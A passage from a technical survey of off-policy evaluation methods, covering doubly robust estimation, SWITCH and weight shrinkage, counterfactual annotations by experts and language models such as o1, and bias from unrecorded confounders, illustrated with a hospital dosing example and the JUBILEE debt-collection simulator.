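then uses the fitted model in the usual DR formula. The factor $(1-\pi_b)/\pi_b$ comes from the variance formula for DR, and the second division by $\pi_b$ makes up for how rarely the action appears in the records. An action that doctors chose 10% of the time gets a weight of 90, and one they chose half the time gets a weight of 2. Ordinary importance weighting would give them 10 and 2.

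Farajtabar and colleagues also derive a version for randomized policies such as the hospital's. If the model has to predict the same safe rate for everybody, this version gives 0.68, the best constant baseline, while ordinary least squares gives 0.925. The direct method would do badly with this model because it would estimate the policy's value as 0.68.

The method adds no bias as long as the propensities are known, which Farajtabar and colleagues assume. They tested it on the nine data sets that Dudík and colleagues had used. When the logging policy chose labels at random, the RMSEs on the four data sets in the main text were:

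| Data set | Plain IS | DR, unweighted fit | DR, importance-weighted fit | DR, variance-minimizing fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.087 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| Satimage | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Pendigits | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Letter | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.032 |

The direct method's RMSE was between 0.38 and 0.57 on all four, so the reward models were very poor. How they were fitted still made a large difference to DR.

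### Using the model alone where weights are large

A better-fitting model leaves the weights as they are. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, suggested a hybrid in reply to Kang and Schafer, which would use DR for most people and the regression alone for those with very small propensities. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík developed a similar idea for contextual bandits, called SWITCH, in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016). The analyst sets a threshold $\tau$, weights the records below it, and relies on the reward model above it. *Off-Policy Evaluation Using Information Borrowing and Context-Based Switching* (2021) notes that the weighted part can be either IS or DR. With DR it is

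$$\hat V_{\text{SWITCH}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \rho_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\rho_i\le\tau\}\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The bias is the reward model's error on the actions above the threshold, averaged over the target policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ a\sim\pi_e}\big[(\hat q(x,a)-q(x,a))\,\mathbf{1}\{\rho(x,a)>\tau\}\big].$$

In the worked example, a threshold of 5 removes the correction for the bold dose, which has a weight of 6. With the model that ignores the dose, the expected estimate is 0.935, further from 0.80 than the direct method's 0.925. The model's estimate is slightly too low for the cautious dose and much too high for the bold one, and SWITCH corrects only the first error. An action gets a large weight because the logging policy rarely took it, so SWITCH relies on the model for the actions with the fewest records to train it.

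Wang, Agarwal and Dudík also proved a lower bound on the mean squared error that holds even if the reward model never converges to the truth. In their tests on classification data, SWITCH substantially improved the balance between bias and variance on several problems. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that, in problems without contexts, a version of SWITCH has the best possible worst-case error up to a constant factor. With enough records, that version becomes plain IS.

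### Shrinking the weights

SWITCH either keeps a record's weight or drops it to zero. Su and colleagues instead replace each weight $\rho$ in the correction by a smaller one, $\hat\rho$, and derive two formulas by minimizing upper bounds on the mean squared error:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{pessimistic}} = \min\{\rho,\lambda\}, \qquad \hat\rho_{\text{optimistic}} = \frac{\lambda}{\rho^2+\lambda}\,\rho.$$

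The pessimistic formula requires only that the reward model's predictions lie between 0 and 1, and it amounts to clipping the weights. The optimistic formula comes from a bound that is tighter when the model is accurate. This formula reduces the largest weights the most. With $\lambda=100$, a weight of 6 becomes 4.4, a weight of 10 becomes 5, and a weight of 100 becomes about 1. In both formulas, $\lambda=0$ gives the direct method and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary DR. The bias is $\mathbb{E}[(\hat\rho-\rho)(r-\hat q)]$, which is zero if the reward model is right.

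These are the RMSEs in the worked example, using the model that ignores the dose, with $\tau=5$ and optimistic shrinkage at $\lambda=100$:

| Records | Direct method | DR | SWITCH | DR with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.043 |

Shrinkage is more accurate than DR up to about 300 records. With more records, shrinkage adds more error through its bias of 0.036 than it removes by reducing noise, unless the analyst raises $\lambda$ as records accumulate.

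The direction of the bias also matters to the hospital. Clipping in plain IS pulls the estimated safe rate toward zero, so it tends to understate a policy's safety. Shrinkage in DR pulls the estimate toward the reward model's prediction, which here is too high for the bold dose. With 1,000 records, the unsafe policy would pass more than 25% of the time with shrinkage, compared with about 5% with ordinary DR.

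Su and colleagues tested their estimators under 108 conditions, using nine data sets and varying the overlap, the number of records and the quality of the reward models. They report that these estimators usually outperformed the best existing methods. They also found that Farajtabar and colleagues' reward models worked poorly with shrunken weights, so an analyst can't simply combine the two remedies. One likely reason is that those models are designed for a full correction. With heavy shrinkage, the 0.68 from the hospital example would pull the estimate well below 0.80.

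The version of Zhu's smoothing estimator that uses a reward model gives up the standard guarantee of double robustness in exchange for less noise.

### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

An analyst considering these remedies has to choose a threshold, a value of $\lambda$ and a reward model without knowing any estimator's actual error. An estimator's variance is fairly easy to estimate from the records, but its bias is not.

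One approach is to add each estimator's estimated variance to its largest possible squared bias and pick the estimator with the smallest total. With 0/1 outcomes, the bias of SWITCH can't exceed the share of the target policy's actions that have weights above the threshold. In the worked example that share is 60%, so the worst-case squared bias is 0.36. This rule would select DR with as few as three records, although SWITCH has the lower RMSE up to about 48 records.

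In 2020, Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy proposed a less cautious approach that compares confidence intervals. The analyst orders the estimators from widest interval to narrowest, moves down the list as long as each new interval overlaps all the earlier ones, and uses the last estimator that passes. A serious bias should push a narrow interval away from the wide intervals of the unbiased estimators.

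With few records, however, the intervals are so wide that they overlap almost any other interval. With 100 records in the worked example, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.99 for DR, and from 0.87 to 0.98 for the direct method with the model that ignores the dose. A simple version of the rule would choose the direct method and approve the unsafe policy. It would usually do so up to about 370 records, although DR is more accurate from about 55 records on.

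For a neural network, the analyst also has to choose how long to train the reward model. Jain and colleagues' correction lets the analyst choose without setting any records aside, provided the logging policy is known. They use the corrected predictions in both the direct method and DR. The choice of stopping point doesn't remove the direct method's bias. Their adjusted direct method estimates the value that the fitted model predicts, and only the adjusted DR estimator targets the true policy value. The newer selection methods in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) are mainly for sequences of decisions.

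Robins and colleagues suggest using double robustness to test the models. The analyst fits several propensity models and several reward models and computes the DR estimate for every pair. If any one of these models is right, all the estimates that use it should agree, apart from noise. In the hospital example, the wrong propensities give 0.80 with one reward model and 0.869 with the other. With 1,000 records, the standard error of that difference is less than 0.01, so the analyst would notice the disagreement.

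Robins and colleagues warn that this method can select a wrong model if the test has little power to reject it. For example, if every candidate reward model leaves out the dose and predicts about 0.925, the estimates that use the wrong propensities will all equal 0.869.

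## Expert annotations of actions that were not taken

The records contain little about the bold dose, and no choice of weights or reward model can change that. A trial would provide more data, but it would expose more patients to the bold dose. Asking experts is less risky. A clinician reads the chart of a patient who got the cautious dose and predicts whether the bold dose would also have been safe. Tang and Wiens call this prediction a counterfactual annotation, and they call the approach "semi-offline" because it lies between relying on old records and trying the policy out.

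### Why annotations can't simply join the records

Simply adding an annotation to the data as another record can bias the estimate, because it changes how often each context appears. Tang and Wiens show this with a small example in which two contexts are equally common. Every action earns a reward of 1 in the first context and 0 in the second, so every policy is worth 0.5. The data contain one record from each context, both with the same action. An expert correctly predicts that the other action would also have earned 1 in the first context. With that prediction added as a third record, two of the three records come from the first context, and the estimated value of a new policy rises to 2/3.

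The annotation was correct, but adding it changed the mix of contexts in the data. A hospital would have this problem if its clinicians were willing to annotate simple charts but not those of patients with kidney disease. The augmented data would then describe a healthier population than the one the hospital treats.

Adding annotations makes the old importance weights incorrect, even when every patient gets the same number of annotations. Suppose experts annotate the untried dose for all 1,000 patients in the worked example. The data then contain 1,000 entries for each dose, but the weights of 0.444 and 6 are correct only for a ratio of nine to one. Averaging all 2,000 entries with those weights gives an expected safe rate of 2.31.

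In *CANDOR*, Mandyam and colleagues tried the naive approach with a doubly robust (DR) estimator on a simulated problem with two contexts. Even with perfect annotations and a reward model of the right form, the root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.317, nearly all of it from bias. Ordinary DR without annotations had an RMSE of 0.108.

### Weights and the augmented logging policy

Tang and Wiens fix both problems by giving each patient $i$ a total weight of 1, which the analyst divides between the recorded outcome and the annotations. The weight on action $a$ is $w_i^a$, with $\sum_a w_i^a = 1$. An action that was neither taken nor annotated gets a weight of zero, and if a patient has no annotations, the recorded outcome gets the full weight. The mix of contexts stays the same because each patient still counts once.

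The mix of actions does change, as if a different policy had made the records. Let $\bar W(a \mid x, a')$ be the average weight on action $a$ among patients in context $x$ who actually got action $a'$. The augmented logging policy is

$$\pi_b^+(a \mid x) = \sum_{a'} \bar W(a \mid x, a')\,\pi_b(a' \mid x).$$

It describes how much of the information in context $x$ concerns action $a$, whether that information comes from outcomes or from annotations. The estimator, which *CANDOR* calls IS+, is importance sampling with this policy in the denominator:

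$$\hat V_{\text{IS}^+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_a w_i^a\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid x_i)}{\pi_b^+(a \mid x_i)}\,c_i^a.$$

Here $c_i^a$ is the recorded reward if patient $i$ got action $a$, and the annotation otherwise.

If experts annotate every untried dose in the hospital example and the analyst splits the weight equally, the augmented logging policy chooses each dose half the time: $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The largest ratio drops from 6 to 1.2. Each weight times its ratio equals the target policy's probability for that dose, so the analyst can estimate each patient's value without the propensities, as $0.4$ times the value for the cautious dose plus $0.6$ times the value for the bold one.

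IS+ also requires less from the records, because $\pi_b^+$ only has to be positive wherever the target policy acts, and an annotation can make it positive for an action the records lack. If doctors had never given the bold dose, plain importance sampling (IS) would estimate a safe rate of 0.38 on average, while IS+ with accurate annotations would average the correct 0.80.

Accurate annotations make the estimate much more precise. Tang and Wiens prove that when every untried action has an annotation, the weights are equal, and annotations vary as much as real rewards, the variance of IS+ never exceeds that of plain IS. The variance that comes from doctors' choices disappears. If each annotation in the example is a yes-or-no prediction that is right on average, the variance per record falls from 2.05 to 0.083, and the standard error with 1,000 records falls from 0.045 to 0.009. Running the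 new policy on 1,000 real patients would give a standard error of 0.013, because a real patient gets only one dose. IS+ looks more precise than a trial because it counts predictions as outcomes.

Missing annotations make the estimate less precise. If experts annotate a random half of the charts, the standard error is 0.015. In other cases, partial annotation can make the estimate noisier than plain IS, because patients with and without annotations have different weights. Tang and Wiens suggest fitting a model to the available annotations to fill in the missing ones. This may add bias, but it reduced the overall error in their tests.

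Their main test used a simulator of sepsis treatment in which each patient needs several decisions. An annotation therefore has to predict everything that follows from an action, assuming that doctors use the new policy from then on. They used the estimators to judge whether each policy in a set was at least as good as the current one. The false approval rate below is the share of policies worse than the current one that were estimated to be at least as good.

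| Method | RMSE | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| IS without annotations | 0.113 | 33.7% |
| Annotations added as extra records | 0.128 | 11.6% |
| Weighted, perfect annotations | 0.013 | 4.5% |
| Weighted, annotations assume the old policy continues | 0.070 | 22.0% |
| Same, after a correction | 0.028 | 4.2% |

Adding annotations as extra records looks fairly safe in the last column only because it rejected nearly every policy, including 78% of those that were as good as the current one or better. The annotations in the fourth row are closer to what clinicians could provide, since clinicians know what usually happens under present practice. The correction in the last row uses a model fitted to the records to estimate how much the choice of later policy matters.

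### When experts are wrong about the bold dose

Clinicians may misjudge a treatment they rarely use, as Mandyam and colleagues point out, and those are exactly the treatments for which the records need help. Let $\epsilon(x,a)$ be the average error of the annotations for action $a$ in context $x$. The bias of IS+ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ a \sim \pi_e}\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\bar W(a \mid x,a)\,\pi_b(a \mid x)}{\pi_b^+(a \mid x)}\Big)\,\epsilon(x,a)\Big].$$

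The factor in parentheses is the share of the information about an action that comes from annotations rather than outcomes.

Suppose the hospital's experts are right about the cautious dose but overrate the bold one by 0.15, putting its safe rate at 0.85 instead of 0.70. With equal weights and an annotation for every untried dose, 90% of the information about the bold dose comes from the experts. The bias is $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.081$, so the expected estimate is 0.881. The standard error is 0.008, so the estimate would exceed the hospital's threshold of 0.85 almost every time.

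Collecting fewer annotations barely helps. If experts annotate half of the charts, the expected estimate is 0.868. Giving each annotation less weight helps more, but the effect is limited because nine times as many patients have an annotation for the bold dose as have an outcome for it. Even if each annotation gets a weight of 0.1 and each recorded outcome gets 0.9, half of the information about that dose comes from the experts. The expected estimate is then 0.845, just under the threshold.

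### Three ways to combine annotations with DR

Mandyam and colleagues ask whether the annotations should go into DR's reward model, its weighted correction or both. Let $\hat q^+$ be a reward model fitted to recorded outcomes and annotations together, and let $\rho_i^+(a) = \pi_e(a \mid x_i)/\pi_b^+(a \mid x_i)$. Their first estimator, DM+-IS, uses annotations only to fit the reward model:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}^+\text{-IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q^+(x_i,a) + \rho_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q^+(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

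DM-IS+ fits the reward model to recorded outcomes alone and uses the annotations in the correction:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM-IS}^+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \sum_a w_i^a\,\rho_i^+(a)\,\big(c_i^a - \hat q(x_i,a)\big)\Big].$$

DM+-IS+ uses annotations in both places, so it is the second formula with $\hat q^+$ instead of $\hat q$.

All three estimators are unbiased when the annotations are right on average and the relevant support condition holds, but only DM+-IS stays unbiased when the annotations are wrong. Its correction weights the differences between predictions and real outcomes by the real propensities. Ordinary DR with known propensities is unbiased for any reward model fitted on other data, including one that has learned from mistaken experts.

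In the other two estimators, the correction compares the reward model's predictions partly with annotations, which moves the estimate toward the experts' opinion. Both have the same bias as IS+, regardless of the reward model. With equal weights and complete annotations, both are identical to IS+, because $w_i^a \rho_i^+(a) = \pi_e(a \mid x_i)$ and the reward model cancels out.

In the hospital example, the reward model for DM+-IS is fitted to about 100 outcomes averaging 0.70 and 900 annotations averaging 0.85, so it predicts a safe rate of 0.835 for the bold dose. The direct method with annotations (DM+) uses this model alone and gives $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.835 = 0.881$, the same as IS+. But the model predicts 83.5 safe outcomes among the 100 patients who got the bold dose, when there were only 70. Weighting the shortfall of 13.5 by 6 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of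 $-0.081$, which brings the estimate back to 0.80.

| Estimator, 1,000 records | Expected value, accurate experts | Standard error | Expected value, bold dose overrated | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR without annotations, correct reward model | 0.80 | 0.028 | 0.80 | 0.028 |
| IS+, DM-IS+, DM+-IS+ or DM+ | 0.80 | 0.009 | 0.881 | 0.008 |
| DM+-IS | 0.80 | 0.028 | 0.80 | 0.029 |

DM+-IS would approve the unsafe policy in about one of every 25 sets of records. The drawback of this protection is that DM+-IS gains almost nothing from accurate experts, because a better reward model can't remove the noise in the outcomes of the 100 patients on the bold dose, which still get a weight of 6. Annotations help it most when the records alone would produce a poor reward model, as when there are many contexts and few records in each.

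With 1,000 records, IS+ has the lower RMSE if the experts are off by no more than about five percentage points on the bold dose. With fewer than about 117 records, it has the lower RMSE even if they are off by 15 points. As with the direct method, though, a lower RMSE doesn't mean safer decisions. With 100 records, IS+ would approve the unsafe policy about 90% of the time, compared with about 29% for DM+-IS.

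### Bias and noise in the annotations

Experts can also be inconsistent without being wrong on average. This adds variance but no bias to all three estimators. For DM+-IS, Mandyam and colleagues derive the variance while treating the fitted reward model as random. The patient and outcome parts are the same as in ordinary DR. The action part splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_b(a \mid x)} - 1\Big)\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat q^+(x,a)\big]\Big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b}\big[\rho^2 e(x,a)^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_e}[e(x,a)]\big)^2\Big].$$

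The first term comes from noise in the fitted model, including noise in the annotations. The second comes from the model's average error $e(x,a)$, including error learned from biased experts.

In the hospital example, the second term is 0.059 when experts overrate the bold dose, compared with 0.764 for the outcome part. The first term is about 0.001. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every annotation would leave it at about 0.001, because the model averages about 900 annotations of the bold dose. IS+ also averages out noise, so the same addition would raise its standard error only from 0.009 to 0.013, which matters far less than a bias of 0.081.

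This works only if the annotations' errors are independent. If the hospital asks one clinician to annotate every chart and that clinician is habitually optimistic, collecting 900 annotations instead of nine will not reduce the bias.

### Simulated experts

*CANDOR* tested the estimators on two medical simulators with controlled errors. In the first, Heartsteps, an app decides each day whether to send a message encouraging the user to walk, and the reward depends on the step count. Each run had 200 records and 200 annotations, and *CANDOR* averaged results over nine combinations of logging and target policies.

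With a correct reward model, the errors of the annotated estimators hardly changed as the annotations became noisier, but grew roughly in proportion to the annotations' bias. They grew fastest for the estimators that use annotations in the weighted part, while the error of DM+-IS changed little with noise or bias. Across the simulated tests with correct reward models, the ordinary direct method and ordinary DR did best, so annotations were of little benefit.

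The researchers then used a reward model that left out the effect of the message, like the hospital model that ignores the dose. They also ran a one-step version of the sepsis simulator, with 1,442 contexts, eight combinations of treatments, 700 records and 700 annotations. In both simulators, DM+-IS had the lowest RMSE or came close to it at every level of annotation bias. In the sepsis test, Mandyam and colleagues also compared DM+-IS with the best estimator someone could choose if they had a correct reward model and knew whether the annotations were perfect. DM+-IS did worse, but the difference was small relative to the reward range of 5.2.

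In the sepsis test, three of the six logging policies never used at least one treatment that the target policy used. DM+-IS has no theoretical guarantee in those cases, and its good average result depends partly on how often the annotations happened to be good enough.

*JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of DM+-IS. The paper presents a simulator for evaluating debt-collection policies and includes a smaller one-step problem with exact propensities and a perfect annotator. Each of 200 runs had 2,000 records, and the target policy's true value was 0.333 per unit of debt. The misspecified reward model used the action but not the context.

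| Estimator | RMSE, correct reward model | RMSE, misspecified reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.097 | 0.153 |
| Plain IS | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| DR | 0.106 | 0.110 |
| DM+-IS | 0.085 | 0.095 |

DM+-IS was best in both columns, with an advantage over DR of 20% in the first and 14% in the second. These gains are modest given that the annotations were perfect, though larger than in the hospital example. Prado and colleagues caution that these conditions favored the method and that the result should not be taken as a recommendation to use annotations of unknown quality.

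### Language models as annotators

Annotating takes a lot of work. With $k$ possible doses, each patient has $k-1$ that the doctor didn't choose, so fully annotating 1,000 charts with five possible doses takes 4,000 predictions. For their test on real hospital data, Mandyam and colleagues used o1, a language model from OpenAI, to produce the annotations.

The data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital. The old policy's records covered patients without kidney disease who got potassium through a drip. The target policy was the way doctors dosed patients with kidney disease, and those patients' recorded outcomes supplied the reference value. The reward was 1 if the patient's blood potassium was between 3.5 and 5 mmol/L about two hours after the dose. The researchers asked o1 to predict the potassium level under a different dose, then converted the prediction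 into a reward.

With 100 annotations, DM+-IS had the lowest RMSE of the estimators, and its 95% confidence interval didn't overlap with the others'. IS+ had the highest RMSE, which suggests that the annotations were imperfect. As the number of annotations grew, DM+-IS's error fell and then leveled off, while the estimators with annotations in the weighted part continued to perform poorly.

This result supports DM+-IS as a practical method, but it doesn't test the theorem, which assumes exact propensities. Here the researchers had to estimate both policies by fitting models to the doctors' choices. The same dose can also affect the two groups of patients differently, because people with kidney disease clear potassium less well. An average over the patients without kidney disease might therefore not match the reference value even with perfect propensities, and an estimator could score well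 partly because one error offset another.

In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) studied language-model annotations in more detail, for hospital patients outside intensive care who got potassium or concentrated sodium. Each prompt contained a summary of the patient's chart, a passage from a clinical reference on what affects blood levels of potassium or sodium, and a question about the patient's level after a different dose. The predictions came from OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

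The researchers first checked the models on doses that patients had actually received. They sorted blood levels into clinical categories, such as below, within or above the normal range, and scored the predictions with a weighted F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and from 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium, with small differences between models.

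*APRIL* used DM+, the direct method with annotations, instead of DM+-IS. Its authors had to infer both policies from limited data and wanted to keep errors in the importance weights out of the estimate. That choice also removes the correction, so any bias in the annotations passes straight into the result. They split the patients in three ways to vary how much the two policies differed:

| Old policy's patients | Target policy's patients | Effect of annotations on RMSE |
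|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Little, because the error was already near zero |
| Without kidney disease (potassium) or cirrhosis (sodium) | With it | Significant reduction in most cases |
| Low doses | High doses | Down by as much as 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium |

Annotations helped most where the records were least informative. The best annotator was o1 for potassium and GPT-4o mini or o3-mini for sodium.

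The benefit leveled off at around 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Adding a second model's annotations didn't help either. For potassium, averaging the predictions of o1 and o3-mini gave a worse estimate than using o1 alone. Mandyam and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on the entropy of the doses in the augmented data,

$$H(A) = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\ln \hat p(a),$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of entries that concern dose $a$. Entropy is highest when every dose is equally common, and the gains faded as it approached that maximum.

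An analyst can use the rule to judge when more annotations from the same source will stop adding coverage, but not whether the annotations are right. In the hospital example, annotating every untried dose brings the entropy to its maximum whether or not the experts overrate the bold dose. If they do overrate it, more annotations would only make DM+ converge more tightly on the wrong value.

*APRIL*'s reward also penalizes abnormal levels lightly for a safety study. It equals 1 inside the normal range and declines slowly outside it. With the range used in *CANDOR*, a dangerously high potassium level of 7 mmol/L would still receive a reward of 0.73. A small error on this scale could therefore hide many harmful outcomes.

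### When the propensities are estimated from counts

In JUBILEE's main debt-collection simulation, DM+-IS gained nothing from annotations. Prado and colleagues sorted the loans into 36 contexts and estimated each propensity as the observed share of loans in a context that got each action. Suppose $n_x$ loans are in context $x$ and $n_{x,a}$ of them got action $a$. The weighted sum of the reward model's predictions, divided by $n_x$, is

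$$\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{a} n_{x,a}\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid x)}{n_{x,a}/n_x}\,\hat q^+(x,a) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\,\hat q^+(x,a).$$

If every action the target policy takes appears in the records for that context, the correction subtracts exactly what the first part of the estimator added. DM+-IS then becomes plain IS, and the annotations don't affect the estimate. In the simulation, the DM+-IS and IS estimates stayed within 0.3 dollars of each other however bad the annotations were.

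To test annotations without this cancellation, the researchers also ran DM+. One version used exact annotations, taken from outcomes simulated under the target policy, and the other used annotations with added noise and a bias equal to a quarter of the largest average reward in any context. The table gives the mean error in dollars for a policy of visiting borrowers at home. The policy's true value was 264 dollars per decision in the first column and 271 in the second.

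| Estimator | No hidden influence on who gets a visit | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, records only | −1.1 | −57.5 |
| DM+, exact annotations | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| DM+, biased and noisy annotations | +208.2 | +212.6 |
| DM+-IS, biased and noisy annotations | −1.0 | −57.4 |

In the second column, factors missing from the records affected both which borrowers got visits and which ones paid. Exact annotations corrected for this in DM+, though they nearly supplied the answer themselves. The bad annotations did not affect DM+-IS, but it kept the full error from the hidden factors because its correction relies on the recorded outcomes.

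### Where the protection ends

The guarantee for DM+-IS depends on having real outcomes for every action that the target policy takes. If the hospital's doctors had never given the bold dose, the correction would include only patients on the cautious dose. The reward model's estimate for the bold dose would come from the annotations alone, and the expected result would be $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.85 = 0.89$. The correction would average zero, so the analyst could not tell from the calculation that anything was wrong.

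Wrong propensities also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the analyst again believes that doctors give the bold dose 20% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. The correction then removes only half of the experts' error, and the expected DM+-IS estimate is 0.84. The unsafe policy would pass about a quarter of the time. Without annotations, the expected DR estimate with the correct one-rate-per-dose model would still be 0.80. Biased annotations can therefore remove the protection that a good reward model would have provided. In a small simulation in *CANDOR*, the bias of DM+-IS grew as the researchers added larger errors to the propensities.

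All four studies used annotations from simulators or language models rather than clinicians. Tang and Wiens say they wanted to understand the method before paying for a user study. They say researchers still need to find out how accurately people can predict the results of treatments that weren't given. They recommend asking for annotations only once a policy has passed every check on the existing records. They also note that annotators can work without knowing which policy is being evaluated, which makes it harder for them to favor it.

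A hospital can check its experts directly by asking them to predict outcomes for doses that patients did get, without showing them the results, as *APRIL* did with its language models. In the example, the experts would predict about 85 safe outcomes among the 100 patients who got the bold dose, but there were 70. That gap is roughly three standard errors, which is large enough to notice. Researchers make a similar comparison when they use a smaller set of human labels to correct a language model's grades. But the hospital's check covers only the patients who got the bold dose. If doctors chose it for patients who looked sturdy, experts could predict those outcomes well and still be wrong about everyone else.

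## Unrecorded causes and actions never tried

When doctors choose a dose partly by how a patient looks, and the chart doesn't record what they saw, the reward model and the importance weights are both wrong, and neither can correct the other. The records also contain no outcomes for actions that doctors never took. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve either problem.

### Sicker patients get the stronger dose

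Suppose 200 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are severely ill in a way that doctors notice at the bedside but don't write down. Doctors give the bold dose to 30% of these patients and to 5% of the others. The bold dose is riskier for the severely ill than for the others, while the cautious dose is safe for 95% of patients in each group.

| | Severely ill | Others | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
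| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Got the bold dose | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe outcomes among them | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Safe rate of the bold dose | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 as recorded |

The charts show only the last column, which matches the worked example. But if every patient got the bold dose, the safe rate would be $0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.85 = 0.80$. The new policy's safe rate is therefore $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.80 = 0.86$, and it should pass the hospital's threshold of 0.85.

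The doubly robust (DR) estimate is 0.80, so the hospital would probably reject the policy. The reward model predicts 0.70 for the bold dose because the severely ill make up 60% of the patients who got it, but only 20% of all patients. The weights also ignore severity, so every bold dose gets a weight of 6, when the right weights would be 2 for the severely ill and 12 for the others. The 70 predicted safe outcomes match the 70 recorded ones, so the correction is zero. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) make the general point that neither the reward model nor the weights can correct for a hidden factor.

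Let $u$ be the hidden factor. If both models fit the records perfectly, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ a \sim \pi_e}\left[\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_u\big(\pi_b(a \mid x,u),\ q(x,a,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\right].$$

The covariance is zero if the hidden factor affects only the choice of action or only the outcome. For the bold dose, the covariance is $-0.01$, and dividing by 0.1 gives the error of $-0.10$ in that dose's estimated safe rate. The new policy gives the bold dose 60% of the time, so the estimate of the policy's value is off by $-0.06$.

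The same charts could come from a hospital where doctors mostly give the bold dose to patients who look sturdy. Suppose half the patients are frail, and doctors give the bold dose to 4% of them and to 16% of the others. If the dose is safe for 30% of frail patients and 80% of the others, the records again contain 70 safe outcomes among 100 bold doses, but the new policy's true value is only 0.71. With 10,000 records, the DR interval would run from about 0.78 to 0.82 in both hospitals and miss the true value in both.

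### A million simulated loans

Prado and colleagues built JUBILEE to measure this kind of error. Each run simulates a million loans, following each one month by month until the borrower pays or the lender writes it off. The lender can do nothing, send a text or app message, phone the borrower, or visit them at home, and can offer a discount of up to 55%. If the borrower pays within nine months, the reward is the loan balance minus the discount offered at the first decision.

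Three hidden traits affect whether a borrower pays: financial resilience, difficulty making payments, and how easy the borrower is to reach. A switch controls whether these traits also affect the lender's choice of action. When it is on, borrowers who have trouble paying and are hard to reach get more calls and visits. The setting with the switch off serves as a control, since the traits then affect payment but not the lender's choice. The true values come from running each policy on three separate simulated populations of a million borrowers, which kept the standard error below two dollars.

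The table shows the average error for a policy that visits every borrower and offers a 27.5% discount. Each row averages 20 runs. The last column uses only decisions that the lender made at random.

| Strength of hidden traits | True value, dollars | DR error, dollars | DR error as a share of true value | Error, random decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, switch off | 275 | −3 | 1% | +9 |
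| 0.2 | 244 | −8 | 3% | −1 |
| 0.4 | 252 | −14 | 6% | +3 |
| 0.6 | 268 | −26 | 10% | +8 |
| 1.0 | 271 | −61 | 23% | +9 |
| 1.4 | 252 | −87 | 34% | +3 |
| 1.8 | 274 | −121 | 44% | −11 |

Visits look less effective than they are because they go to the borrowers least likely to pay. The estimates for a policy of sending text messages stayed within one standard error of the truth at every strength, because the hidden traits have no direct effect on who gets a text. The same records can therefore give reliable estimates for one policy and badly misleading estimates for another.

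A second study of 80 runs kept the strength at 1.0 and compared results with the switch on and off for the same simulated borrowers. It used two versions of the simulator, which differ in how well each kind of contact works as a debt gets older. With the switch on, DR underestimated the visit policy's value by 21% in both versions. Its 90% intervals contained the true value in 35 of 40 runs with the switch off, but in only 4 of 40 with it on. The intervals were also narrower with the switch on, at about 59 dollars compared with 71, so the biased estimates looked more precise.

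The effect on decisions depended on the goal. By the study's reward, the visit policy was the worst of four candidates, so underestimating it did little harm. It was the best when the researchers counted the cash borrowers paid and left out the cost of visits. On that measure, DR picked the visit policy in 19 of 40 runs with the switch off and in 1 of 40 with the switch on.

The sizes of these errors depend on settings that the researchers chose rather than fitted to real loans. They also adjusted the basic payment rate to keep payments rare as the hidden traits became stronger, so the rows of the table differ in more than one way. The switch changes how a borrower's recorded payment delays affect the choice of contact. The simulation shows that DR estimates can be off by a fifth or more while their intervals look normal, but not how large the error would be for a real lender or hospital.

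### Why the estimators agreed

Comparing several estimates can miss such an error. In JUBILEE, the direct method, importance sampling (IS), self-normalized IS, DR, and DR with an annotated reward model agreed to within 0.3 dollars on the visit policy, even when all five were wrong by 121 dollars.

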